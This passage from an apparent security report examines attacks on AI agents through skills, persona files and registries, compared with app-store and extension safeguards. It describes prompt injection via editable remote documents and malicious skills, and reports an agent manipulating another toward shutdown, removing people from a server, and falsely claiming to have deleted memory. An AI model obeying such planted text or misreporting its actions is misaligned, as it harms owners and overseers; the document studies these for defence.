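Nobody has confirmed the figure of 26,000, and AIR was launching its own marketplace of managed skills when it published the result. The method is not in doubt, because real attack campaigns had already been using it for months, submitting clean skills and keeping their malware elsewhere.

Scanners can at least warn about the link. An audit page from March, skills.sh's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026), shows that Snyk already had a warning category for outside addresses that control an agent at run time. But many skills have such links. Firmis Labs, a small security vendor, scanned 40,059 skills and found that 2,104 (5%) fetch untrusted content, and most of those skills are presumably harmless.

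Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, used this arrangement routinely. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined by reading a skill file from the site. The file instructed the agent to add a periodic task that would fetch a page from Moltbook and follow it if four hours had passed since the last check. The site displayed 32,912 agents at the time. Whoever controlled that page could have given most of them a new instruction within hours, and no registry would have had a new version to review. Willison worried that the site's owner might act against the users or that somebody might break into the site.

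### A constitution that a stranger could edit

An agent can come to depend on outside text without installing anything. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines and had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line.

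A researcher who did not own the agent Ash suggested that they write a constitution together for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, which carries information from one session to the next. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. One holiday called for pirate jargon and other odd styles of speech. Another, the "Agents' Security Test Day", called on Ash to get other agents to shut down, and a third let Ash send professional emails without permission. The researcher also added a table of banned members.

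When the researcher reminded Ash of the holiday and told it to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules. It sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. It also shared the link with other agents and explained the document to them, although nobody had told it to. Any agent that adopted the constitution from that link would have been open to the same edits.

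This happened to one agent running on one model, Kimi K2.5, and the researcher prompted it to look at the altered rules, so the case does not show how common such failures are. Agents in the same study also resisted cruder attacks. One refused every attempt to make it forward a malicious message disguised as a system broadcast. Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than plain commands would have, and Ash's part in writing the document may also have helped the attack succeed. Ash had no way to notice that the text had changed since it agreed to it. If it had saved the text instead of the link, the later amendments would not have reached it automatically.

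### Harmless until it is popular

A publisher can also build a reputation with a harmless version and then replace it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs such a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied Paperclip's entire public repository and published it under a very similar name. Three days later the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

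On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to the skills, with instructions for agents to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials and sent what it found to the attacker. That day the six skills on the site's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs between them. By 2 August the family's total had passed 1.7 million.

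Zenity Labs could not determine the number of victims, and the install total does not measure it. One person can produce many installs, and the skills came from one repository and often referred to each other. People who copied only the skills before 11 July also received clean files, and the harmful instructions reached them only if they updated. Because of the harmless period, the attacker could target both existing users who accepted the update and newcomers who chose the skills because they were popular.

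Even someone who checked the update could have missed the harmful command. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, and the command was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. Other skills in the family didn't contain the command but could lead the agent to the skill that did.

The same attacker put similar malware into two packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills, by contrast, stayed up for three weeks after they became harmful. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests that skill registries do not yet get the outside scrutiny that PyPI gets.

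### When the agent's own files change

OpenClaw agents can edit every file that defines them, including SOUL.md and their operating instructions. A skill can therefore change an agent's persona without anyone releasing a new version of the persona.

*Church of Molt*, a skill published on ClawHub by molteper, offers agents membership of "the first AI agent religion". Its join script registers the agent on the church's website with a name and a verse. The script then adds a passage about the church's identity and tenets to SOUL.md, creating the file if necessary, and writes a separate memory file. In later sessions, the model receives the passage as part of the agent's persona.

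The skill states its purpose openly, and few people seem to use it. A copy of the listing from April 2026 shows 2,700 downloads but only four installs. It is interesting mainly because the reviewers changed their assessment. In April, OpenClaw's reviewer rated the skill benign with high confidence and treated the edit to SOUL.md as something users should expect and approve. ClawHub's *Church of Molt* (2026), an audit dated 10 May, describes the same edits but gives the skill a warning, because later sessions may adopt the church's outlook even if the user did not intend a lasting change. The warning seems more appropriate, because someone who wants to see an agent perform a ritual once has not clearly agreed to change every later conversation.

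Such files can also change when no skill is involved. In another *Agents of Chaos* test, a researcher adopted the same Discord display name as the agent's owner. The agent compared account numbers and refused to cooperate in the existing channel, but in a new private channel it accepted the impostor as its owner. On request, it then wiped or altered the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. Agents can also edit their own personas, as MJ Rathbun may have done.

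It is unclear how often deliberate tampering occurs. Firmis Labs found patterns for altering other agents' system prompts in 637 of its 40,059 skills (1.6%), but a match does not confirm an attack.

### Why uninstalling may not be enough

Uninstalling Church of Molt does not remove the passage it added to SOUL.md. ClawHub's audit advises users to back up SOUL.md before running the script, and to delete the added section and the memory file by hand if they change their minds. Moltbook's skill similarly adds an instruction to the agent's list of periodic tasks, so an agent may keep fetching Moltbook's page and following the instructions on it after its owner has deleted the skill.

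These traces are easy to find because they include their source. Memory can be harder to clean. Before compressing a long conversation, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information, and the agent writes these notes in its own words. Suppose the garden-shop owner removes plant-order after twenty orders because she no longer wants to pay extra for peat-free compost. The agent's memory may still contain the line "The shop prefers peat-free compost." The publisher's preference now looks like something the agent learned about her, and searching for the skill's name will not find it.

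Other effects are outside the workspace. A program the skill installed may still be running, another agent may have adopted the instructions, and an attacker keeps any password the skill has already sent. Zenity Labs therefore advises anyone whose agent ran the malicious program to treat the whole machine as compromised, and anyone who can't rule out that it ran to replace every credential the program could have reached.

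Asking the agent to forget is not a reliable remedy. When a researcher demanded that Ash delete what it had stored about people, Ash said it had deleted the memory but had only removed names from the file. It also said the record was gone while the information was still in its current session. An owner has to check the files directly and start a new session.

The most dependable cleanup is to restore the workspace from a copy made before the installation. The files are plain text, so copying the folder before each installation takes almost no time or storage. But restoring an old copy also removes everything useful the agent has learned since, so it is a poor option if the owner discovers the problem months later. In that case she can compare the old and current files line by line and decide which changes to keep.

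### Pinning

Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact reviewed version. A cryptographic hash function *H* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. At review, the installer records

*h* = *H*(*f*ᵣₑᵥᵢₑwₑd)

and the agent program accepts the file it is about to load only if

*H*(*f*ₙₒw) = *h*

With SHA-256, a common hash function, the chance that an unrelated file has the same fingerprint is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Pinning would have kept the later change from reaching people who had installed the clean Paperclip skills. It would not have protected people who first installed the skills after 11 July, because they would have pinned the harmful version.

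A pin is useful only if the agent program checks it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35806* (2026) records that OpenClaw did not enforce integrity checks on downloaded plugin archives before version 2026.4.8, so someone could substitute an altered package without detection.

A similar flaw affected four coding agents that appeared to support pinning. These agents install plugins, which can contain skills, from a catalogue that can pin a plugin to one commit, a saved state of its repository identified by a hash. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code while the plugin still appeared to match its pin. Catalogue operators could not fully fix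 this because the flaw was in the agents.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that updates had fixed Claude Code and Codex by late September. Nobody had reported a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to repair Gemini CLI, which it was retiring for most users. The release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code did not mention the flaw, so users who read them to decide whether to update would not have learned of it.

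The attack requires control of the repository, which rules out most strangers but not a dishonest publisher, a thief with the maintainer's password or a new owner. AIR also says that repository takeovers affected 925 skills in use and 134,000 agents. These figures, like the count of 26,000, come from a company that sells an alternative to public marketplaces.

Even a working pin covers only the files whose fingerprint the installer recorded. Red Hat (2026) notes that when a plugin connects to an outside tool server, a pin can fix the server's address, but whoever runs the server can change its answers without a commit or review. A perfect pin check would have passed brand-landingpage both before and after AIR changed the documentation. A registry could require publishers to put all standing instructions inside the package, much as browser-extension stores ban remote code. This would work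 for the setup steps in brand-landingpage and the routine that Moltbook's agents follow, but agents would still have to read new posts and web pages.

Pinning also blocks fixes. If the publisher of plant-order corrects a mistake that sends orders to the wrong address, a pinned copy keeps sending them there until somebody approves the new version. Waiting a week before accepting any update is a compromise. In the Paperclip campaign, a week's delay would have blocked both PyPI packages, which researchers spotted within hours, but not the harmful skills, which remained available for three weeks.

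### Signatures

A signature adds evidence of who approved a file. The publisher signs the file's fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. This protects against an attacker who takes over the repository but not the key, because they cannot sign a replacement.

A signature does not protect the installer from the publisher. AIR could have signed brand-landingpage, and the attacker behind the Paperclip copies could have signed every version, both clean and harmful, with the same key. Checking those signatures would have confirmed that the files came from the look-alike organisation, which helps only if the installer knows the real organisation's name.

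One of the two PyPI packages shows another weakness in provenance. The attacker's public repository contained harmless-looking source code and an automated process that published the package to PyPI. PyPI accepted the package because it came from that repository's process. But the process fetched a separate file that the attacker had uploaded by hand, rather than building the package from the public code. The link between repository and package was genuine, but reading the public source code would not have shown what the package contained.

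### Read-only persona files

The simplest protection for SOUL.md and AGENTS.md is to let the agent read them but not change them. This works only if the agent can't lift the restriction. An agent that runs commands under the account that owns a file can usually make the file writable again. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unrestricted command-line access, and some had administrator rights. The agent's owner therefore needs to keep the files under a separate account or supply them from outside the sandbox.

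A properly protected SOUL.md would have stopped Church of Molt's script from adding its passage there, but not from writing to memory. It would not have helped Ash, whose link to the constitution was in a memory file. Blocking an agent from writing to its memory would also prevent it from learning its owner's habits.

Some owners want the persona to develop. They can let the agent save proposed changes in a separate draft, then copy over the ones they approve. This takes effort, and an owner who approves twenty drafts in a row may stop reading them, but the draft at least makes each change visible.

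### Declared permissions

Publishers could also state what a skill needs, and agent programs could refuse everything else. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in April 2024, worked roughly like this. Each plugin listed its operations in a fixed format and could perform only those operations, on the provider's servers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* compares that design with today's skills. The skill specification lets publishers declare capabilities but does not require agent programs to enforce the declarations. Soul Spec's allowed-tools field is likewise information for the installer and does not restrict the agent.

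The restrictions on a skill depend on where it runs. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but can have the user's full privileges in Claude Code, which has since added optional isolation. Because a skill doesn't have to list the access it needs, neither the user nor an auditing tool can easily tell whether a sandbox is strict enough. A single approval can also last indefinitely. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated ransomware in a skill that, once approved, could read and write files, download code and use the network without further approval.

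An enforceable system would give a skill only the tools that appear both in its declaration and in the owner's list of permitted tools:

*T*(available) = *T*(declared) ∩ *T*(permitted by owner)

This is easy to apply to a script that runs as a separate program. Written instructions are harder to confine, because they enter the same context as everything else the agent is doing. If plant-order is not allowed to send email but another skill is, the agent still has an email tool, and the program cannot reliably determine which skill's text led the model to use it. Unit 42 describes the result as a lack of isolation between a skill and the agent's authority.

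One solution is to run each skill in a separate helper session that has only the permitted tools. OpenClaw's helper sessions do not receive SOUL.md, so any boundary that must apply to the skill also has to be in AGENTS.md or in controls outside the model.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its work requires, regardless of the instructions in its files. An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the local files, passwords and services. Shapira and colleagues put theirs on separate virtual machines, where an owner can grant access one service at a time, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not change it. On their Discord server, which lacked such limits, Ash could enforce the stranger's list of banned members only because it had the power to remove people.

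The garden-shop owner could give her agent a payment card with a £400 monthly limit, a list of three approved suppliers and access to the shop's order mailbox but not her personal email. A hijacked agent could still waste £400 or misuse the order mailbox, but it could not empty her bank account. Limiting access in this way, known as least privilege, is probably the most useful protection here because it also works against instructions too new for scanners to detect.

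It does not restore her priorities, though. An agent that pays up to 10% extra for peat-free compost can spend about £36 of each month's £400 on the publisher's preference without exceeding the limit or using an unapproved supplier. Tighter limits also make the agent less useful, and if she has to approve every order, she might as well place them herself.

### Recalling installed copies

Removing a skill from a registry stops new installations through it but does not delete existing copies. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them. Copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories, on sites that collect skills and on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that people who had installed the skills were not safe until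 they removed them themselves.

A more effective recall would require registries and agent programs to cooperate. The registry would publish a list of withdrawn versions, and each program would check its installed files against the list, stop loading any match and tell the owner why. OpenClaw already records where an installed skill came from, which is part of the information needed. A recall notice should also list the files the skill is known to change and the passwords it may have taken, since disabling the skill does not undo either kind of damage.

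Such a system would miss copies that people had edited or passed on by hand. Zenity Labs published fingerprints of the harmful archives, but changing one character gives a copy a new fingerprint.

Recall also gives the registry power over other people's agents. If a registry mistakenly withdrew the plant-order skill in April, garden shops could lose their ordering system during their busiest season. The program could suspend confirmed malware automatically and ask the owner before suspending anything else, particularly when the complaint concerns a skill's values.

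### Several installed files at once

Most of these remedies apply to one file at a time, but an agent may be following a persona, a rules file and twenty skills from different publishers. Suppose the garden-shop owner's persona file tells the agent to act without bothering her, while plant-order requires approval for any purchase over £100. Both instructions are reasonable, and the agent's choice between them may depend on the model, the wording and which text it read last.

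The developers' rankings of authority do not resolve such conflicts, because the persona and rules files share one system prompt and the skill gets its authority from that prompt. When two skills fit the same task, the agent may choose the one with the more persuasive description.

Some files contain claims that they should take priority. The text of brand-landingpage described its linked documentation as the ground truth. The Paperclip copies described their own installation method as the only supported one and directed agents away from the legitimate package. An agent that accepts such claims will tend to follow whichever publisher asserts its authority most strongly.

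The owner should therefore set the order of precedence in a file she wrote herself. She could add a few lines to AGENTS.md saying that her spending rules come before any persona or skill, and that the agent must ask her when two installed files conflict. The model can still ignore these lines, so any rule that must hold, such as the £400 limit, belongs in the payment card's settings.

Files that are each safe alone can be harmful together. For example, one skill might save customers' addresses in a notes folder, and another might publish that folder on the shop's website. A registry cannot test every combination. ClawHub had 68,096 skills in July, which make about 2.3 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or differences between models.

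An owner has a much smaller problem, because she needs to test only the set she uses. She can run the before-and-after comparison with her other files already in place, so that it measures what the new file changes in her agent. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the fingerprints of her installed files in a fixed order, she can also pin the whole set with one combined fingerprint:

*h*(set) = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₙ)

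The symbol ‖ means joining the fingerprints end to end. If any file changes, the combined fingerprint changes too, and she knows to run the tests again. Switching to a different model is also a reason to repeat them, even if no file has changed. Memory files change every day, so she has to leave them out of the combined fingerprint and read them from time to time instead.

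## Lessons from app stores and browser extensions

Agent registries are about a year old, but Apple and Google have vetted third-party software for much longer. Apple opened the App Store in 2008 and reviews every app before release. Google launched the Chrome Web Store in 2011 for browser extensions, small programs that add features such as ad blocking or translation to Chrome. Both companies check publishers, examine submissions, limit what the software can access, distribute updates and remove software they later find harmful. Some of these controls would work equally well for a persona file or a skill, but others depend on the product being code.

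Browser extensions are more like skills than apps are. Like a skill, an extension runs inside a program that already has access to the user's accounts, and most extensions come from little-known publishers. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that 64% of extensions had fewer than 100 users.

### Who is publishing

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company turned down more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025 and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns.

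Google's rules also provide for suspending publishers who repeatedly break them, but Google has not enforced this consistently. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) tracked the Chrome Web Store daily for four years and found 6,156 publishers with more than one extension taken down. Of these, 663 still had an extension in the store that probably broke the rules. Hsu and colleagues found one developer with 1,041 extensions removed for malware and 434 still available.

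Identity checks apply to instruction text unchanged, because they don't depend on what the publisher submits. ClawHub's minimum account age makes an attacker wait but doesn't establish who the attacker is. A single publisher made more than half of the malicious skills that researchers confirmed in early 2026, so even a simple rule to recheck everything from a publisher after one confirmed case could have helped a great deal. However, strict checks exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone writing a persona for a religious minority in a country that persecutes it.

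### What reviewers reject

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives the official figures:

| App Store, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 (23%) |
| Submissions approved after an earlier rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed from the store | 166,899 |
| Removed for fraud | 90,608 |
| Removed in a clean-up of outdated apps | 72,271 |

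Most rejections have little to do with safety. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover matters such as crashes and unfinished apps, in about 65% of rejections, and its safety rules in only 7%. The rejection rate was slightly higher in 2024, at 25%, but Apple removed about half as many apps that year, according to AppleInsider.

These numbers measure how much Apple does, not how many harmful apps it misses, and Apple has an interest in presenting its store as safe.

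A registry could have people review more of its listings than its size suggests. At its fastest reported pace, ClawHub would add about 125,000 listings a year, 1.4% of the submissions Apple handled. Updates would add to the reviewers' workload, but the main obstacle is money. Apple collects commissions and membership fees from developers, and a free registry has no comparable income.

Human review also works well for spotting misleading descriptions and undisclosed commissions in skills. It is less useful for predicting how a skill will behave, because a reviewer can check a calculator app's sums but cannot try a skill on every model.

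### How long harmful extensions stay available

Hsu and colleagues studied 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. They treat this as a minimum because an extension could have been harmful before that update. The longest case, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total, counting each person once for every extension they installed.

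Moreno and colleagues used a larger set of 366,617 extensions and measured the time from the release of the offending version. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) studied extensions that publishers had listed in both the Chrome and Microsoft Edge stores.

| What the researchers measured | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on Chrome, from last update to removal | 380 days (mean) | Hsu and colleagues |
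| Malware on Chrome, from release of the offending version to removal | 282 days (median) | Moreno and colleagues |
| All rule-breaking extensions on Chrome, including likely ones still available | 581 days (median) | Moreno and colleagues |
| Malware still on Edge after Chrome had removed its counterpart | 551 days (mean) | Chaudhry and colleagues |

The malware figures cover only extensions that Google eventually caught and exclude any it missed. Skill registries are too new for a fair comparison. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks, which looks short next to these figures, but nobody knows how many other malicious skills remain undetected.

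User ratings gave little warning. Hsu and colleagues found that more than half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and that the rest had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for extensions with no known problems.

Chrome also let in many near-copies of extensions it had already removed. Moreno and colleagues estimate that 86% of rule-breaking extensions were copies of this kind. The estimate depends on software that was right about 83% of the time on test pairs, and on the assumption that a close copy of a banned extension breaks the rules too. Hsu and colleagues give a smaller example that is easier to verify. Nine screenshot extensions had the same background script, and Google removed three of them on three separate dates between January and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime.

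Comparing new submissions with removed ones should be easier for text than for code. ClawHub already computes embeddings for its search and could also use them to detect reworded copies of banned skills. Matches should be reviewed rather than automatically removed, because attackers also copy legitimate products, and banning everything similar to a malicious copy would also ban the original. Moreno and colleagues give the example of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet whose code malicious extensions have reused.

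The Edge results suggest that skill registries could make an even easier improvement by exchanging removal notices, especially since many of them list the same GitHub files. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions still available on Edge when their study ended, even though Google had removed the Chrome versions for malware. In December 2025 they reported seven malicious extensions to Microsoft, which removed five within a day, so it could evidently recognise the problem once somebody pointed it out. The notices would need to include reasons. Google publishes none for 72% of the extensions removed from Chrome's store, so outsiders can't tell whether Google banned an extension or its author withdrew it.

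Harmful extensions have remained a problem in 2026. *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware in images* (Hale, 2026) reports that Microsoft removed 119 extensions from the Edge store in June, which had been downloaded 2.6 million times since 2021. In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a smaller group that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

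The October case is closer to a biased specification. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that extensions with 13.4 million installs sent users' searches through the operators' servers to earn money. The ClawHub skill money-radar did much the same with referral links.

### Permissions work on code

Every Chrome extension includes a file, manifest.json, that lists the browser functions and websites the extension needs. The browser withholds restricted functions that the file doesn't list. Hsu and colleagues found two extensions with identical code, one of which Google had labelled malicious. The other did not request two of the permissions that the harmful part of the code needed, so that part could not run.

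Permissions are less useful for telling good publishers from bad ones. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions and benign ones a median of one, but both groups mostly requested the same functions. Malicious extensions were also less likely to ask for access to every website. Many listed a large number of Google addresses instead, perhaps because a request for every site leads to closer review.

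For agents, permissions carry over to tools and files, with the difficulties of enforcement that arise when several skills share one session. They do not carry over to the effect of the words themselves. Let *A* be the set of actions an agent is able to take. A permission system removes actions from *A*. An instruction changes

P(*a* | *x*), for *a* in *A*

which is the probability that the agent takes action *a* given the text *x* in its context. If a tool is off limits, no sentence can make the agent use it. But among the actions that remain, a sentence can make the agent prefer almost any one to another. An agent that may send email can send a fair reference for a former employee or a damaging one, and both need exactly the same permission.

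Code can abuse its existing permissions too. An extension that legitimately reads every page to translate it can also record every page. But a programmer has to write the recording function, and a reviewer may find it, whereas an adjective in a persona file might have an equivalent effect.

### When an extension changes hands

QuickLens was a Chrome extension that let its roughly 7,000 users search anything on their screens with Google Lens. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer offered it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. The owner listed on its store page changed on 1 February 2026, and the new owner released a malicious update on 17 February. The extension still worked as before, but it also removed security protections from the pages users visited and checked an outside server for new code every five minutes.

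ShotBird, a second extension by the same developer, followed a similar course. It had only 800 users but carried Google's "Featured" badge, awarded under an earlier owner. After the extension changed hands, it showed users a fake Chrome update that led to the installation of a password-stealing program.

ShadyPanda, a group that the security company Koi Security described in December 2025, ran ordinary browser extensions for years without needing to buy any, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). One of them, a clean-up tool called Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installs and both "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, once five of the group's extensions had passed 300,000 installs in total, it sent out an update that made each browser fetch and run new instructions every hour. Chrome and Edge installed the update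 automatically.

Of the 4.3 million users in the headline figure, only the 300,000 who had installed those five extensions fit the pattern of long good behaviour followed by one bad update. The other 4 million had installed five different Edge extensions, which appeared in 2023 and collected searches, mouse clicks and browsing histories. Koi attributes both operations to one group because they used similar code and shared servers, which is reasonable evidence but not proof. Microsoft said in Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* that it had removed the extensions, but it did so only after Koi published its findings.

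Tuval Admoni, a researcher at Koi, blamed a system that reviews submissions and then relies on "trust after approval". Apple faces the same tactic. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit fraud. They made up about 35% of the apps it removed that year. Apple also reviews updates and rejected nearly 800,000 of them.

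Automatic updates deliver security fixes and malicious changes equally fast. About 98.5% of app updates on Apple's devices are automatic. OpenClaw users update their skills by running a command, so both malicious changes and fixes spread more slowly.

Controls on changes of ownership apply fully to instruction text. A registry could show the date on which a skill or persona last changed hands, remove its badges at that point, hold the new owner's first update for review, and ask existing users whether they want to keep receiving updates. Text updates are usually easier to review than code updates, since a reviewer can read the changed lines of a persona file in a minute. Chaudhry and colleagues found that 20% of malicious Chrome extensions had changed their publisher's name, compared with 11% of all extensions. That difference is far too small to justify a ban, but it could help a registry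 decide what to check first. Selling the whole account along with its password leaves no such trace.

### The ban on remote code

Since late 2020 Google has been moving extensions to a new set of technical rules called Manifest V3. One rule requires an extension to include all its code in the package that the publisher submits, because reviewers can't check code that the extension downloads later. Adoption was slow, and about 62% of extensions still used the previous version in July 2023.

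QuickLens shows how a publisher can get around the ban. The extension downloaded its malicious code as text and saved it in the browser's storage. On each page, it created an invisible one-pixel image and set the saved text to run as code when the image loaded. A reviewer reading the submitted files would have found only a function that creates images.

Even perfect enforcement would leave a gap, because the rule covers code but not data. An extension may still download a weather forecast, a list of blocked sites or a table of prices, because it would be of little use without new data. This distinction makes sense in a browser, where a price list does nothing until code reads it.

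The distinction between code and data doesn't hold for an agent, because a downloaded document can change its behavior much as downloaded code can change a browser extension's. The product list that money-radar fetched would count as data in an extension, yet it shaped the agent's advice. The ban therefore applies to a skill's standing instructions, but not to the information an agent reads afterwards.

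### Disabling installed copies

Koi pointed out that ShadyPanda's means of attack remained in infected browsers even after the stores had removed the extensions. Moreno and colleagues explain that, since version 117, Chrome has used Google's removal labels to disable malware already installed and to warn users about other removed extensions.

Agent programs could do the same with skills, though this would not undo changes to the agent's memory or persona file.

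The labels also have to be accurate. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to the store even though Google had at some point labelled them as malware. In 21 of these cases, the stated reason for removal had changed although Google had removed the extension only once. Some of the 104 may have been fixed, and others may have been labelled wrongly. A registry that disabled installed skills would need a quick way to reverse its mistakes.

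### The case against strong gatekeepers

A company that can keep out malware can also keep out competitors, charge for entry and remove lawful products. Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases in apps and has restricted how developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million for those restrictions. Critics make a related complaint about Google's Manifest V3, which banned remote code but also removed a function that ad blockers used to stop unwanted requests. Google earns most of its money from advertising. Its security reasons may well be sincere, but outsiders cannot easily separate them from its commercial ones.

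Governments also use gatekeepers. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps in response to official demands, 1,213 of them (59%) in Russia. It removes an app only in the country that demanded the removal, which suggests that many of these apps broke a local rule and were not dangerous in themselves.

Developers won 423 (1.6%) of their 26,305 appeals against removals from Apple's App Store in 2025. Apple says the rate is low because most of the apps involved were fraudulent or illegal. That may be true, but Apple judges the appeals itself, and the rate would be just as low if it were unwilling to admit mistakes. EU law requires a separate complaints procedure for businesses. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records just 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, handled in about four days on average.

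These problems would be worse for specifications that express values, because other researchers can't test a finding that a persona is too religious, too disrespectful or too sceptical of the government in the same way they can test a finding that an app steals passwords. If one registry supplied most of the world's persona files, it would face the same government demands as Apple, and its staff's opinions would shape which kinds of assistant people could easily get. A company that sold its own skills through its own registry would also be tempted to rank them first.

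### A minimum check and several stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act tries to reduce gatekeepers' power while keeping some of the safety they provide. It requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors, and since March 2024 Apple has allowed people in the EU to install iPhone apps from other companies' marketplaces. Apple kept one check for all apps, called notarisation. Automated scans and human reviewers check for malware, fraud and apps that don't work as described, but they don't apply the App Store's rules about acceptable content or business models. Apple signs the apps that pass, and iPhones block unsigned apps.

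In February 2025, Apple notarised a pornography app called Hot Tub for the third-party marketplace AltStore PAL, then publicly objected when the marketplace described the app as approved by Apple. The incident was embarrassing, but the system worked as designed, with Apple checking that the app was safe to run and AltStore PAL deciding that it was worth offering.

Developers in the EU can choose among app stores, but Apple still decides which stores may operate and which apps get a signature. Apple initially charged large developers who chose the new terms a fee for each installation, even if they never used its store. In May 2026 it still distinguished "approved alternative app marketplaces" from illicit sources, and said that in the previous month it had stopped 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from the illicit ones.

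This division of work is probably the app-store practice that best suits value specifications. A minimum check could cover what nearly everyone who installs one wants: a known publisher, no hidden text, no theft, no standing instructions on outside pages, and a description that mentions any preference or commission. Separate registries could then select personas and skills for different communities and openly disagree about which values are good. Rathbun's persona file would probably pass the minimum check, but a registry for workplace assistants could still decline to list it.

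Enforcement would be much weaker than on an iPhone, where Apple controls the operating system that checks the signature. OpenClaw is open source and its persona files are plain text, so a user can remove the check or paste in a file from a chat message. An agent program could warn about unsigned files and refuse to load them by default, which would protect people who install things without much thought. It could not reasonably go further, because an agent's owner needs to be able to write her own SOUL.md without anyone's permission.

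## Lessons from shared content-moderation rules

Competing registries with openly different values would be new for AI agents, but people have subscribed to strangers' judgements about content for more than twenty years. Ad blockers hide what a handful of volunteers consider an advert, and mail servers reject mail from senders that an outside organisation considers spammers. The lists these tools use are a closer precedent for value specifications than apps or extensions are, because the subscriber adopts other people's decisions about what is acceptable without changing the software that carries them out.

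### Four kinds of subscription

An ad blocker relies mainly on filter lists to identify adverts. These are text files with one rule per line. One rule might stop the browser from contacting an advertising company's servers, and another might hide any part of a page labelled "sponsored-box". The ad blocker downloads the lists, checks the browser's requests against them, and fetches new versions at intervals set by each list's operator. Rick Petnel wrote the best-known list, EasyList, in 2005 for an extension whose owner had practically abandoned it. uBlock Origin, a free ad blocker, turns on EasyList and several other lists by default, and users can turn off any of them.

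Email servers use blocklists to check a sender while its message is arriving. Spamhaus, founded in London in 1998, runs the most influential ones. Suppose a computer with the internet address 192.0.2.5 tries to deliver a message. The receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, puts them in front of the blocklist's domain name, and looks up the result the way it would look up a website. If Spamhaus has listed the address, the lookup returns a code for the type of listing, such as a known source of spam or a home connection that shouldn't send mail directly. Otherwise the lookup finds nothing. The server's operator decides whether to reject mail from a listed address or only add to its spam score.

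Mastodon is social-media software that anyone can run on their own server. Thousands of these servers exchange posts with each other and with compatible software, forming a network called the fediverse. An administrator cannot delete a post on somebody else's server, but can block the whole server. Administrators share lists of servers to block because trolls can set up new ones quickly, in 20 minutes by the estimate of an interviewee quoted in Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists*. They can import a list once or subscribe to it. GoToSocial, a program compatible with Mastodon, fetches each subscribed list every night and turns the entries into blocks, or into drafts for the administrator to review (*Domain Permission Subscriptions*). Mastodon planned to offer the same choice by the end of 2026 (*Sovereign Tech Agency funding*, 2026).

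The social network Bluesky separates judging a post from deciding what to do about it. A labeler is an account that publishes tags, such as "rude" or "spam", for posts and other accounts. When a user subscribes to a labeler, the app looks up its tags for each post. The user's settings determine whether a tag hides the post, covers it with a warning or has no effect. Bluesky runs its own labeler and opened the system to others in March 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 62 labelers by 1 May and found that community-run labelers had issued 88.7% of the tags in April. That share doesn't measure their influence, because an automated labeler can tag a million posts for a few dozen subscribers.

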